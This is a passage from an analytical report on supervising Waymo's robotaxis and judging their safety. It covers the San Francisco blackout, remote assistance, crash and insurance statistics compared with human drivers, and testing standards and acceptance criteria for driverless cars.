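Those percentages understate the harm, because a few badly placed cars can cause a lot of it. At least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

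Emergency staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. An official told a hearing that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one waited on hold for 53 minutes (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). Since July 2026, state law has required a line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. Even a quick answer might not have been enough. The fire department's deputy chief of operations told the hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car, so firefighters have to.

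The cars could mostly handle a dark signal, but supervision meant to prevent rare mistakes at junctions left cars stopped in them. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The timeline mostly supports him, since Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge, and then took almost another hour to suspend service. But the cars were also designed to wait for a supervisor's answer, with no good alternative if none came.

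The connection can also fail. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and that an earthquake or fire could leave hundreds of stopped cars in the way of rescuers. Waymo says a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. It blamed the December stoppages on the backlog of requests.

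Remote staff faced another difficulty because some robotaxis were blocking others. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, someone may have to free certain cars before others, or free several at once. A remote assistant who handles one car's question at a time may not see that the obstacle ahead is another Waymo waiting in the same queue.

### What changed afterwards

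Waymo now gets an automatic alert when cars' questions about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. By the arithmetic above, this is the right kind of fix, but it also reduces supervision at each junction, which is safe only if the cars' judgement is as good as Waymo believes.

At the San Francisco hearing in March, the company's representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents but wouldn't say how many people they had added. They also wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into the cars' software, which would have kept cars away from emergencies without anyone having to answer a question. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*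 (2025) that the blackout showed a need to regulate how companies use remote operators.

Another mass stoppage followed on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Remote advisers cannot recharge a car's battery. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for standards on robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

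Pony.ai faced a similar situation in September 2025, when a hailstorm hit Beijing and its cars' fallback systems brought them to the side of the road. Yu Fei, a remote assistant, recalled in KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* that she spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling the passengers. She was very busy, but a car at the roadside can usually wait for attention with less harm than one in the middle of a junction. The account doesn't include how many cars stopped or whether any blocked traffic, so it doesn't show that Pony.ai would have managed San Francisco's blackout better.

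### Which failures can a person fix in time?

Human supervisors are most useful when a car has stopped safely, has identified the question it needs answered and can wait. This is true of most questions about roadworks, and it was true in the Austin bus case until the agent answered. Supervisors are least useful when a car misinterprets the scene and keeps driving, as happened with the Waymos that entered closed freeway lanes.

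Constant remote monitoring would catch some of those cases, but only slowly. If 70 agents shared 3,000 cars and looked at each for five seconds, an agent would get back to the same car after about three and a half minutes. That might be soon enough to direct a car out of a closed lane if it was still there, but it would almost always be too late to stop one from passing a school bus.

| Problem | Person in the driver's seat | Remote assistant |
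|---|---|---|
| Split-second hazard, such as a child running into the road | Sometimes, if already watching and ready to brake | No, because an answer takes seconds |
| Ambiguous scene while the car is stopped, such as a dark signal or a school bus | Yes, though people also misjudge such scenes | Usually, if an assistant is free and answers correctly |
| Blocked route | Usually, by driving around or turning back | Often, by suggesting a path; otherwise a crew has to come |
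| Failure the car never notices, such as driving in a closed lane | Sometimes, if the driver realises soon enough | Rarely, unless someone is monitoring the car or a passenger calls |

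## What does the crash record show?

Most of the failures described so far ended with a stuck car, a broken traffic rule or a long delay, and few injured anyone. Waymo's crash figures are consistent with this, since its driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance.

On 24 September 2026, Waymo published results for the 271.3 million rider-only miles its cars had driven by the end of June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. "Rider-only" is Waymo's term for driving with no human driver in the vehicle. The table counts crashes regardless of fault.

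| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
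| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |

Waymo gives some of these counts directly, and the others follow from its percentages. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human figures. For example, seven pedestrian crashes are consistent with a long-run average of 2.8 to 14.4 over that distance, and even 14.4 is 84% below the human figure of 93.

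The size of the reduction depends on the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with the 169 expected of human drivers, a reduction of only 48%.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo takes its crash counts from these reports, many of which describe trivial bumps. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes with vehicles or fixed objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. People rarely report such bumps to the police, so Waymo concentrates on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments.

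In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report some crashes with under $1,000 of damage, though they must still report those in which their own car hit something. Waymo (2025) therefore stopped comparing minor property-damage crashes with human figures. The change doesn't affect the counts of injuries and airbag deployments.

Waymo requests the police report and counts a crash as causing serious injury if the police recorded anyone as incapacitated or killed. Until the report arrives, Waymo marks the case as unknown, so the count of three could rise. Waymo's earlier comparison, which ran to December 2025, also implies three such crashes. If no police reports are outstanding, Waymo's cars would therefore have had none in the first half of 2026, when human drivers would have had about 20.

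The human figures come from state police records and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. They cover passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because when two human drivers collide, both vehicles' miles are in the total. Nationally, police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

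NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose people crash four times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs. If Waymo's cars drive half their miles in each, the benchmark is three crashes per million miles, even if most human driving happens in the suburbs. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because its source for human mileage gives only annual averages.

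Waymo's researchers used these methods in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles of driving (Kusano et al., 2025). According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), the study sorted crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The latest figures show the same pattern over nearly five times the distance.

### Does an outside count agree?

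Quartz reported that critics have called for more independent evaluation because much of the data comes from Waymo or from studies done with the company. The most thorough outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Its mileage data still comes from Waymo, which also quotes the institute's research chief among its "safety research partners".

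Teoh and colleagues dealt with under-reporting differently. They read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous brand. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. This method didn't require them to assume how many crashes people fail to report. They excluded about a quarter of the incidents, such as those on private property, and answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the rest.

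That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, although the confidence interval for that figure barely includes no difference.

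The two analyses' results are close overall but differ for San Francisco. The table compares injury crashes per million miles. The last column shows the human rates from Teoh and colleagues, adjusted with Waymo's correction for unreported injuries.

| City | Waymo's cars | Waymo's human benchmark | Human rate from Teoh and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
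| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.87 |

Waymo's estimates of the human crash rate in Phoenix and Los Angeles are almost identical to those of Teoh and colleagues, but its estimate for San Francisco is 3.6 times as high as theirs. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gives most weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This is probably the main reason for the gap, because dense neighbourhoods have more crashes. Waymo's approach is reasonable, but San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes Waymo expects from human drivers, so the headline figure depends heavily on that city.

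### How much could the assumptions matter?

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, since nobody inside can get hurt. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, nobody was in the Waymo. Jang found that 44% of crashes with someone aboard the driverless car injured at least one person, compared with 28% of all driverless crashes in a sample that included Cruise as well as Waymo.

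Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so empty seats can't explain most of the difference.

A rough calculation shows how much each assumption matters. The table changes one at a time and then all three together.

| Assumption | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
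| Waymo's own | 82% |
| The police hear about every human injury crash | 74% |
| Every Waymo that crashed had someone aboard | 72% |
| San Francisco's human rate is the lower one | 71% |
| All three changes | 33% |

The last row is harsher on Waymo than the evidence justifies, because people certainly leave some injury crashes unreported and Waymo's cars drive in dense parts of San Francisco. But it shows that "82%" is less precise than its narrow confidence interval suggests, because the interval accounts only for chance, and the choice of benchmark affects the figure more.

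The result for serious injuries is more robust. It includes no correction for unreported crashes, and even if San Francisco's benchmark were cut by the same factor of 3.6, about 35 crashes would be expected. Waymo had three, which is 91% fewer.

The human drivers in both comparisons include drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. Teoh and colleagues consider this a legitimate baseline but stress that beating it doesn't make a service "safe". A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers drive, so researchers can't calculate their crash rate in the same way.

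### What do insurance claims add?

Insurance claims are a second measure, and they don't depend on police reports. They also come closer to measuring fault, because they record cases in which somebody sought money for damage or injury from the driver or the driver's insurer.

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 3.8 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same zip codes. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims. A later study covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), property-damage claims were 88% lower and bodily-injury claims 92% lower.

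Waymo's use of newer cars explains very little of the difference. In the later study, the reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which can brake automatically in an emergency.

Insurance claims are also an imperfect measure. A cyclist who falls while avoiding a stopped robotaxi may never file one, and a company that records every trip on video can contest a weak claim more easily than an ordinary driver. Still, police records, airbag counts and insurance claims are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction by a similar amount.

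### Has Waymo driven far enough to say anything about deaths?

Deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive a long way without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

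The calculation assumes that fatal crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. If a fleet averages *m* fatal crashes over some distance, the chance that it has none is *e*⁻ᵐ, which drops to 5% when *m* is about 3.0. A record with no fatal crashes therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have produced more than three on average. At the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, an average of three takes about 275 million miles.

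One fatal crash raises the limit to 4.7, the expected number of fatal crashes *m* at which the chance of seeing one or none, *e*⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*), is 0.05. Two fatal crashes raise it to 6.3. The last column applies these limits to Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

| Fatal crashes | Upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed to beat 1.09 per 100 million | Highest plausible rate for Waymo, per 100 million miles |
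|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million | 1.10 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million | 1.75 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million | 2.32 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million | 2.86 |

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports up to December 2024. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths, but its "serious injury or worse" category includes them. At most three of its crashes through June 2026 were therefore fatal, unless a case with a missing police report was fatal. Even if none were fatal, Waymo was about four million miles short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold at the end of June. Waymo (2026) says its cars drive more than four million miles a week.

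But the national rate isn't the right comparison, because it covers every kind of road and counts deaths, while Waymo's figures count vehicles in fatal crashes. Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a closer match. On ordinary streets in the four urban areas they studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

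If Waymo had had at most one fatal crash, its record would already show a lower rate than this benchmark. With two, the record would fall just short of showing that, and with three it would clearly fall short, even though three is half the number expected from human drivers. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

The serious-injury result became clear much sooner, partly because such crashes are about ten times as common as fatal ones. A larger difference between two rates also takes fewer miles to confirm, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains.

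Simulation can fill some of the gap. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But human drivers were involved in all of these crashes, so the test can't include a kind of fatal crash that only a robotaxi would cause.

### What the figures leave out

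Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a separate result, so the low injury rates don't show whether the cars are safe around closed freeway lanes, which led to California's ban. The cars also avoid some of the worst conditions. They drive on streets the company has mapped, and Waymo suspends service when it expects floods. The figures for human drivers include people who drove through storms.

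Some differences in conditions favour Waymo, but the lack of an adjustment for time of day may make it look slightly worse than it should. In the data from Teoh and colleagues, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This may be because Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher.

The comparison counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo. Police records also leave out vehicles that made no contact. But this rule excludes a January 2024 incident in which a moped rider fell after a remote operator's wrong command sent a Waymo through a red light, because the account mentions no contact. It also excludes harm caused by delaying an ambulance. Human drivers cause harm without contact too, but a fleet that sometimes stops in the middle of a junction may cause more of it per mile.

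If another driver runs into a stopped Waymo, the crash does count, so stopping in bad places could help explain why front-to-rear crashes have fallen least. The simpler explanation is that Waymo's software can keep the car from hitting things, but can do much less to stop other drivers from running into it.

The violations that led to the recalls over school buses and closed lanes caused no known injuries, so they barely affect a crash rate. They may be less dangerous than they look, or the lack of injuries may be luck, since there is usually no child in front of a school bus when a car illegally passes it.

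Finally, the figures combine every version of the software since driverless service began, so one bad release might not be noticeable in the average. The overall rate has been fairly steady. By December 2025 Waymo's cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the miles added since then, including Atlanta's, had about 0.61, a difference within the range of chance. At four million miles a week, a release used for two months covers about 35 million miles. Human drivers would have seven or eight serious-injury crashes over that distance, so a release with none would be good evidence on serious injuries. A lack of deaths would be almost no evidence on fatal crashes, because human drivers would have fewer than one over the same distance.

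### Why can't other companies be compared?

Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data for this kind of analysis. Teoh and colleagues found that the others release very limited figures or none, and no national rule requires them to. In the final sample, Waymo had 488 crashes, Cruise 141 and Zoox 53, including crashes with a safety driver aboard. Zoox's crash rate was lower than Waymo's only if its cars drove more than about 11% as far as Waymo's, and the crash reports don't show whether they did.

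*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, a 2024 study, used mileage data to compare Cruise's and Waymo's early driverless service in San Francisco and found a higher crash rate for Cruise. Waymo's good record therefore does not show that driverless cars in general are safe.

Jang studied the kinds of crash the cars have, which doesn't require mileage data, and so could include every company that files federal reports. In rear-end crashes, human drivers are the striking driver as often as the struck one. In the more serious rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, the automated car struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time it was struck. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.14, with an interval from 0 to 0.45. Cars from other companies, mainly Cruise, therefore also seem to have been good at not hitting the vehicle ahead, though the ratio doesn't measure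 how often they crashed.

Crash reports are hard to compare between companies. When nobody is at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search for "None" in the reports from 2021 to 2024 would find 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

Towing is also a misleading measure of how serious a crash was. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Companies often tow a car because it can no longer drive itself, even if the damage is slight. If researchers count any crash with a tow as serious, backing accidents appear to make up ten times as large a share of serious driverless crashes as of serious human ones. If they count only tows of the other vehicle, no backing accidents remain in the serious group.

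Nearly all the cars running Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" feature have a driver supervising, so their crash rate measures the software and the driver together. Nobody outside the company can tell how many crashes the drivers prevented. Owners also choose when to switch the feature on. If they use it mainly on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, its crash rate will look low compared with an average for all roads. A fair comparison would need the mileage figures that NHTSA has requested from Tesla.

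Aurora's trucks run long distances on freeways, so a benchmark for passenger cars on city streets would be wrong for them. The federal reports cover only American roads, so they leave out the taxis that Baidu and Pony.ai run in China.

### Would the cars be as safe without remote help?

On every mile in Waymo's record, the car could ask a person for help. The record also reflects managers' decisions to close freeways to the cars and suspend service before storms. Waymo's crash rate is therefore the rate for cars and staff together. The company says remote assistance has helped it grow safely.

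In California, remote staff helped at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, they would have helped about 1.3 million times over all 271.3 million miles. The crash record does not show how many of those stops would have led to an injury crash without help. If one in 10,000 had, Waymo would have had about 130 more injury crashes, and its total would still be 69% below the human figure. If one in 1,000 had, Waymo would have had about 1,300 more and done worse than human drivers.

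The lower figure seems more plausible because a car that gets no answer usually stays where it is, and the companies don't rely on remote staff to prevent collisions. Remote help also sometimes makes things worse, as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin did. Removing remote staff might mainly lead to thousands of blocked streets and stranded passengers, which would barely show up in crash statistics. But to avoid blocking streets, a company might program its cars to proceed when in doubt, which could raise the injury rate.

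Waymo already has the data to test this. It could check whether cars that waited longest for an answer, as many did in the San Francisco blackout, had more crashes afterwards. It could also publish requests per mile alongside injuries per mile for each software release. If requests fell steeply while injuries stayed low, the cars would be safely handling more of the driving by themselves.

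## How is a problem judged to be solved?

Waymo resumed freeway service in June 2026 after updating its cars' software for roadworks. Five months later, California's regulator decided the danger remained. Waymo and the regulator may have disagreed about the evidence, but they may also have meant different things by "solved". The word can mean that the software scores well on a test set, that the failure stops happening on the road, that the remaining risk is below some limit, or that the cars stay safe after the company removes the people who used to help them.

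The table applies each meaning to closed freeway lanes.

| Meaning of "solved" | Evidence needed | Closed freeway lanes in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good test scores | A high pass rate on recorded or simulated closures | Probably met in June, though Waymo hasn't published the scores |
| No recurrence | No new incidents over many closures | Not met, with eleven incidents in six weeks |
| Acceptable risk | Expected harm below an agreed limit | Disputed, since nobody was hurt but the state saw an imminent hazard |
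| No human role | The same results without staff who plan around closures or guide cars out | Not met |

The first row is an inference. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes a safety review before every safety-relevant software update, so the June software presumably passed one.

The incidents that Waymo later listed began in October, so at the end of September there would have been none to list. But if confusing closures had come up once every two months on average, there would have been a 22% chance of three months without an incident even if the update had done nothing.

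A clean record would also have left the human role in place, because Waymo's June remedy relied partly on planning staff and remote assistants.

### Which scenarios should a car have to pass?

Testers break driving into scenarios, which are short situations with adjustable details, such as the car's speed, the gap between cones and the time of day for a lane closure. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) describes how to decide whether a system passes. Testers choose a sample of scenarios, run them and score the outcomes by fixed rules. Where safety has to be balanced against something else, such as cost, they estimate how likely and how severe the failures are and compare the result with a tolerable level of risk.

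A judgement that a problem is solved is only as reliable as the sample of conditions used to test it. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as how fully a dataset includes the conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain. To measure this, engineers need a list of what the domain contains. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) builds one by combining 21 driving behaviours with road and weather conditions. For example, 21 behaviours, five kinds of weather, four kinds of road and three levels of light would give 1,260 combinations. A company that tested 1,200 of them could report about 95% coverage.

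That figure would measure how much of the list the tests cover, not how much of what happens on the road. If nobody had thought of a police traffic break, it would be missing from both the tests and the list of 1,260. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) criticises methods based on predefined tags because they depend on experts' knowledge and can't detect a kind of scenario that has no tag.

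The same study describes another approach, which treats scenarios as balls drawn from an urn. If there are 100 categories and each makes up 1% of driving, a company needs about 760 randomly recorded scenarios to be 95% sure of having seen every category. Adding a category that makes up only one scenario in 100,000 raises that number to about 300,000. The calculation helps with planning, but someone must first decide how rare the rarest important category is.

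More data doesn't always help either. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that a badly designed collection effort may never reach full coverage, however long it runs. If the recording cars stop driving at 9 p.m. and road crews close lanes at 10, another million miles on that schedule will add no data on night closures.

European researchers are trying to widen coverage by pooling scenario databases. According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), the SUNRISE project has connected separate databases so that a tester can search them as one. A related project, SYNERGIES, is developing measures of how representative the contents are. Pooling should help with events that one company has met and another hasn't, but not with events that are new to everyone.

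In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study across several companies, practitioners who test self-driving systems said it remains unclear when test coverage is sufficient, and none reported an established method for deciding. One also warned that scenarios generated by AI to be as difficult as possible can become unrealistic. Engineers could then waste months on failures that don't matter.

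### Dangers that nobody has listed

The international standard ISO 21448 deals with unlisted situations. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm that occurs even though no part has broken. For example, a car that drives between two cones because its planner prefers the empty lane is working as built, but its design is inadequate.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely.

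| | The car responds safely | The car responds unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the scenario | Passing a parked van | Freeway closures, after the first incidents |
| Engineers don't know the scenario | A strange object that the car happens to avoid | Perhaps a police traffic break, before November 2026 |

Engineers try to shrink both unsafe groups. For known dangers, they look for weaknesses in perception, planning or control, write scenarios that would expose them and set pass-fail criteria for the car's behaviour, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025). They then redesign the system or restrict where it drives. They search for unknown dangers with long road tests and software that generates unfamiliar traffic, and each one they find becomes a known danger.

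This is a sensible way to organise the work, but the boundaries between the groups depend on how engineers describe a scenario. After June, Waymo could reasonably have classed "freeway closure" as known and safe. The November incidents suggest the label covered many layouts, some of which the cars still handled incorrectly.

ISO 21448 requires an argument that few enough unknown dangers remain, rather than a complete list of them, which would be impossible. The evidence for that argument has to be indirect, such as how many miles the cars have driven without a new kind of failure.

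### What a safety case adds

UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, requires the developer to write a safety case. The case starts with a broad claim, such as "the car does not drive in closed lanes". Narrower claims support it, for example that the car recognises cones at night, that its planner won't route it across them to avoid a merging truck, and that it leaves promptly if it enters a closed lane by mistake. Each narrower claim needs evidence, such as simulations, track tests or road data.

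The structure makes gaps easier to see. A reviewer could ask what supports the claim about leaving promptly. That would have been a good question to ask Waymo, whose November recall covered cars that entered a closed lane and kept driving.

UL 4600 relies on monitoring after release to catch situations that nobody foresaw. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), it requires safety performance indicators and a process for reporting problems on the road back to the engineers. An indicator for the closed-lane claim might be the number of times cars enter a closed lane per 1,000 closures they encounter. If that number exceeds its limit, the claim is false as written, even if nobody has been hurt, and the developer has to fix the design or the argument.

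*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* also argues that when there are very many rare hazards, developers can't ignore the chance that serious risk remains after release. Under a standard like this, any judgment that a problem is solved is provisional. The weakness is that the public may be exposed to a hazard before the indicator changes.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

A safety case needs a definition of "safe enough". Engineers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains that acceptance criteria determine which level of risk is unreasonable, and that a system counts as safe if its remaining risk is below that level. Whoever sets the criteria therefore largely decides whether a system is judged safe.

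*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a release. Six of them have the most to do with supervision.

| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | How the car handles conflicts that others start, compared with a model of an attentive human |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
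| Impeded progress | Rates of bad stops, slow driving and cars that need retrieval, compared with targets |
| Rules of the road | Scores on groups of scenarios, plus violations per mile or successes per encounter |
| High severity | Coverage of foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Field safety | Monitoring after release, with the power to suspend service |

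The other six cover system hazards, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, software bugs, and the tracking of unresolved risks.

The high-severity criterion deals most directly with unlisted events. Waymo's reviewers assess how confident they are that few dangerous scenarios remain unknown, based partly on how often new ones appear. Favarò and colleagues call this a qualitative assessment. They publish no targets for any criterion, and they write the cut-off for which scenarios get priority as "X%". They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure and then on the numbers.

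Waymo can also approve a limited release, by starting with a few cars, capping the fleet's total mileage, or allowing more miles in one city than another. Suppose new software has an undiscovered fault that shows up, on average, once every five million miles. If Waymo caps the first stage at 500,000 miles, the fault has only about a 10% chance of appearing. The cap protects the public, but it also means that a clean first stage is weak evidence that the fault isn't there.

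At Waymo, specialists in each method recommend targets and report results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation, which makes them harder to change after a bad result, and has people outside the review teams test the reasoning. But the reviewers that Favarò and colleagues describe work for Waymo, and the board that approves the targets also decides whether the software has passed. Without knowing the targets, outsiders can't tell whether the June software failed to meet a strict standard on the road or met a lenient one.

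Favarò and colleagues say the criteria are not sufficient by themselves. They also think nobody can yet combine the different risks into one number, so the final judgement is partly qualitative. Waymo acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show readiness.

### When do the surprises run out?

A company could use the rate at which new kinds of failure appear to decide when to stop looking for them. New kinds become rare once a fleet has found most of a short list, but keep appearing if the list is very long. The table uses Koopman's two imaginary worlds, in which a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, to show how many new kinds a fleet would discover in each successive 100 million miles.

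| Miles driven | New kinds, if 100 exist | New kinds, if 100,000 exist |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 million | 63 | 100 |
| Second 100 million | 23 | 100 |
| Third 100 million | 9 | 100 |
| Fourth 100 million | 3 | 100 |
| Fifth 100 million | 1 | 100 |

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. That total falls in the third row, where the two worlds already look very different.

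A company needs a target to use this as a stopping rule. If it wants to be 95% confident that new kinds of danger appear less than once per 100 million miles, it must drive 300 million miles without finding one. At four million miles a week, that takes 75 weeks.

But the software won't stay the same for 75 weeks. Waymo's August 2025 release gave its cars a new way to fail around school buses, so miles driven before a major change count for less. Moving to a new city or type of road has a similar effect. The rate also falls if the company searches less thoroughly, for instance by having fewer people review recordings. And a low overall rate could hide a new kind of failure that kills people. A company should therefore count dangerous kinds of failure separately, keep its search effort constant and report the rate for each release and city.

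### Do fewer interventions mean better driving?

For years, the best-known public measure of progress was the disengagement, when a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or some other concern. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports that companies with testing permits drove more than nine million miles in the state in the year to November 2025. The department publishes their disengagement reports annually but says they aren't designed for comparing companies.

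A company that tests on quiet suburban streets will have fewer disengagements than one that tests downtown at rush hour. A nervous driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, so the count can fall because drivers have become complacent. To find out whether a takeover prevented anything, engineers have to simulate what the car would have done next. Disengagement reports also don't cover cars running under deployment permits, so the measure is no longer available once the public starts to ride.

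California decided to replace disengagements with more specific events. The department's proposal included traffic violation notices from police, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, along with crashes and mileage. These are better measures of harm and disruption, but a car that drives smoothly into a closed lane might not be recorded under any of them unless an officer writes a notice. It doesn't brake hard, get stuck or hit anything, and if the software works as designed, the company may not regard the event as a system failure.

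A company can reduce its driverless cars' requests for remote help by setting the cars to request it less readily. This makes requests an imperfect measure of progress, though they seem like a natural replacement for disengagements. In the imaginary fleet used earlier to illustrate false alarms, catching 95.5% of difficult situations instead of 99% would cut total requests by 82% but raise the number of missed situations from 40 to 180 a week. Judged by requests per mile alone, the fleet would appear to have improved greatly.

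Companies could guard against this by checking random stretches of driving in which the car didn't ask for help. With 180 misses in four million miles, a reviewer would find one every 22,000 miles on average, or about every 1,100 hours of recordings at 20 mph. With 40 misses, finding one would take 5,000 hours on average. A large company could afford this, particularly if software reviewed the recordings first, and the results would help show whether a low request rate means that the car needs little help or that it fails to ask.

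The count of failures after a remedy is harder to manipulate and closer to what the public cares about. It can still mislead when the cars have had few chances to fail, so the right measure is failures per encounter with the situation the remedy addresses. For example, Waymo's driverless cars can't currently enter a closed freeway lane because they aren't on freeways, and they pass few school buses in July.

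To be 95% confident that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures it encounters, a company needs about 3,000 encounters in which the car never enters. If it enters once, the company needs about 4,700. Several cars that meet the same row of cones on the same night should count as one encounter, because their decisions aren't independent.

### What does the law ask for?

California's rules, approved in April 2026, combine a minimum test distance with a judgement about risk. A company must test first with safety drivers and then without them. Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters that each phase requires 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* notes that up to 400,000 of the truck miles may come from comparable testing in other states.

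The distance for cars, 50,000 miles, is enough to reveal gross incompetence but little else. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes over that distance. A company that had none would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that its rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human benchmark. Its cars would have had a 0.5% chance of meeting a situation that arises once in 10 million miles.

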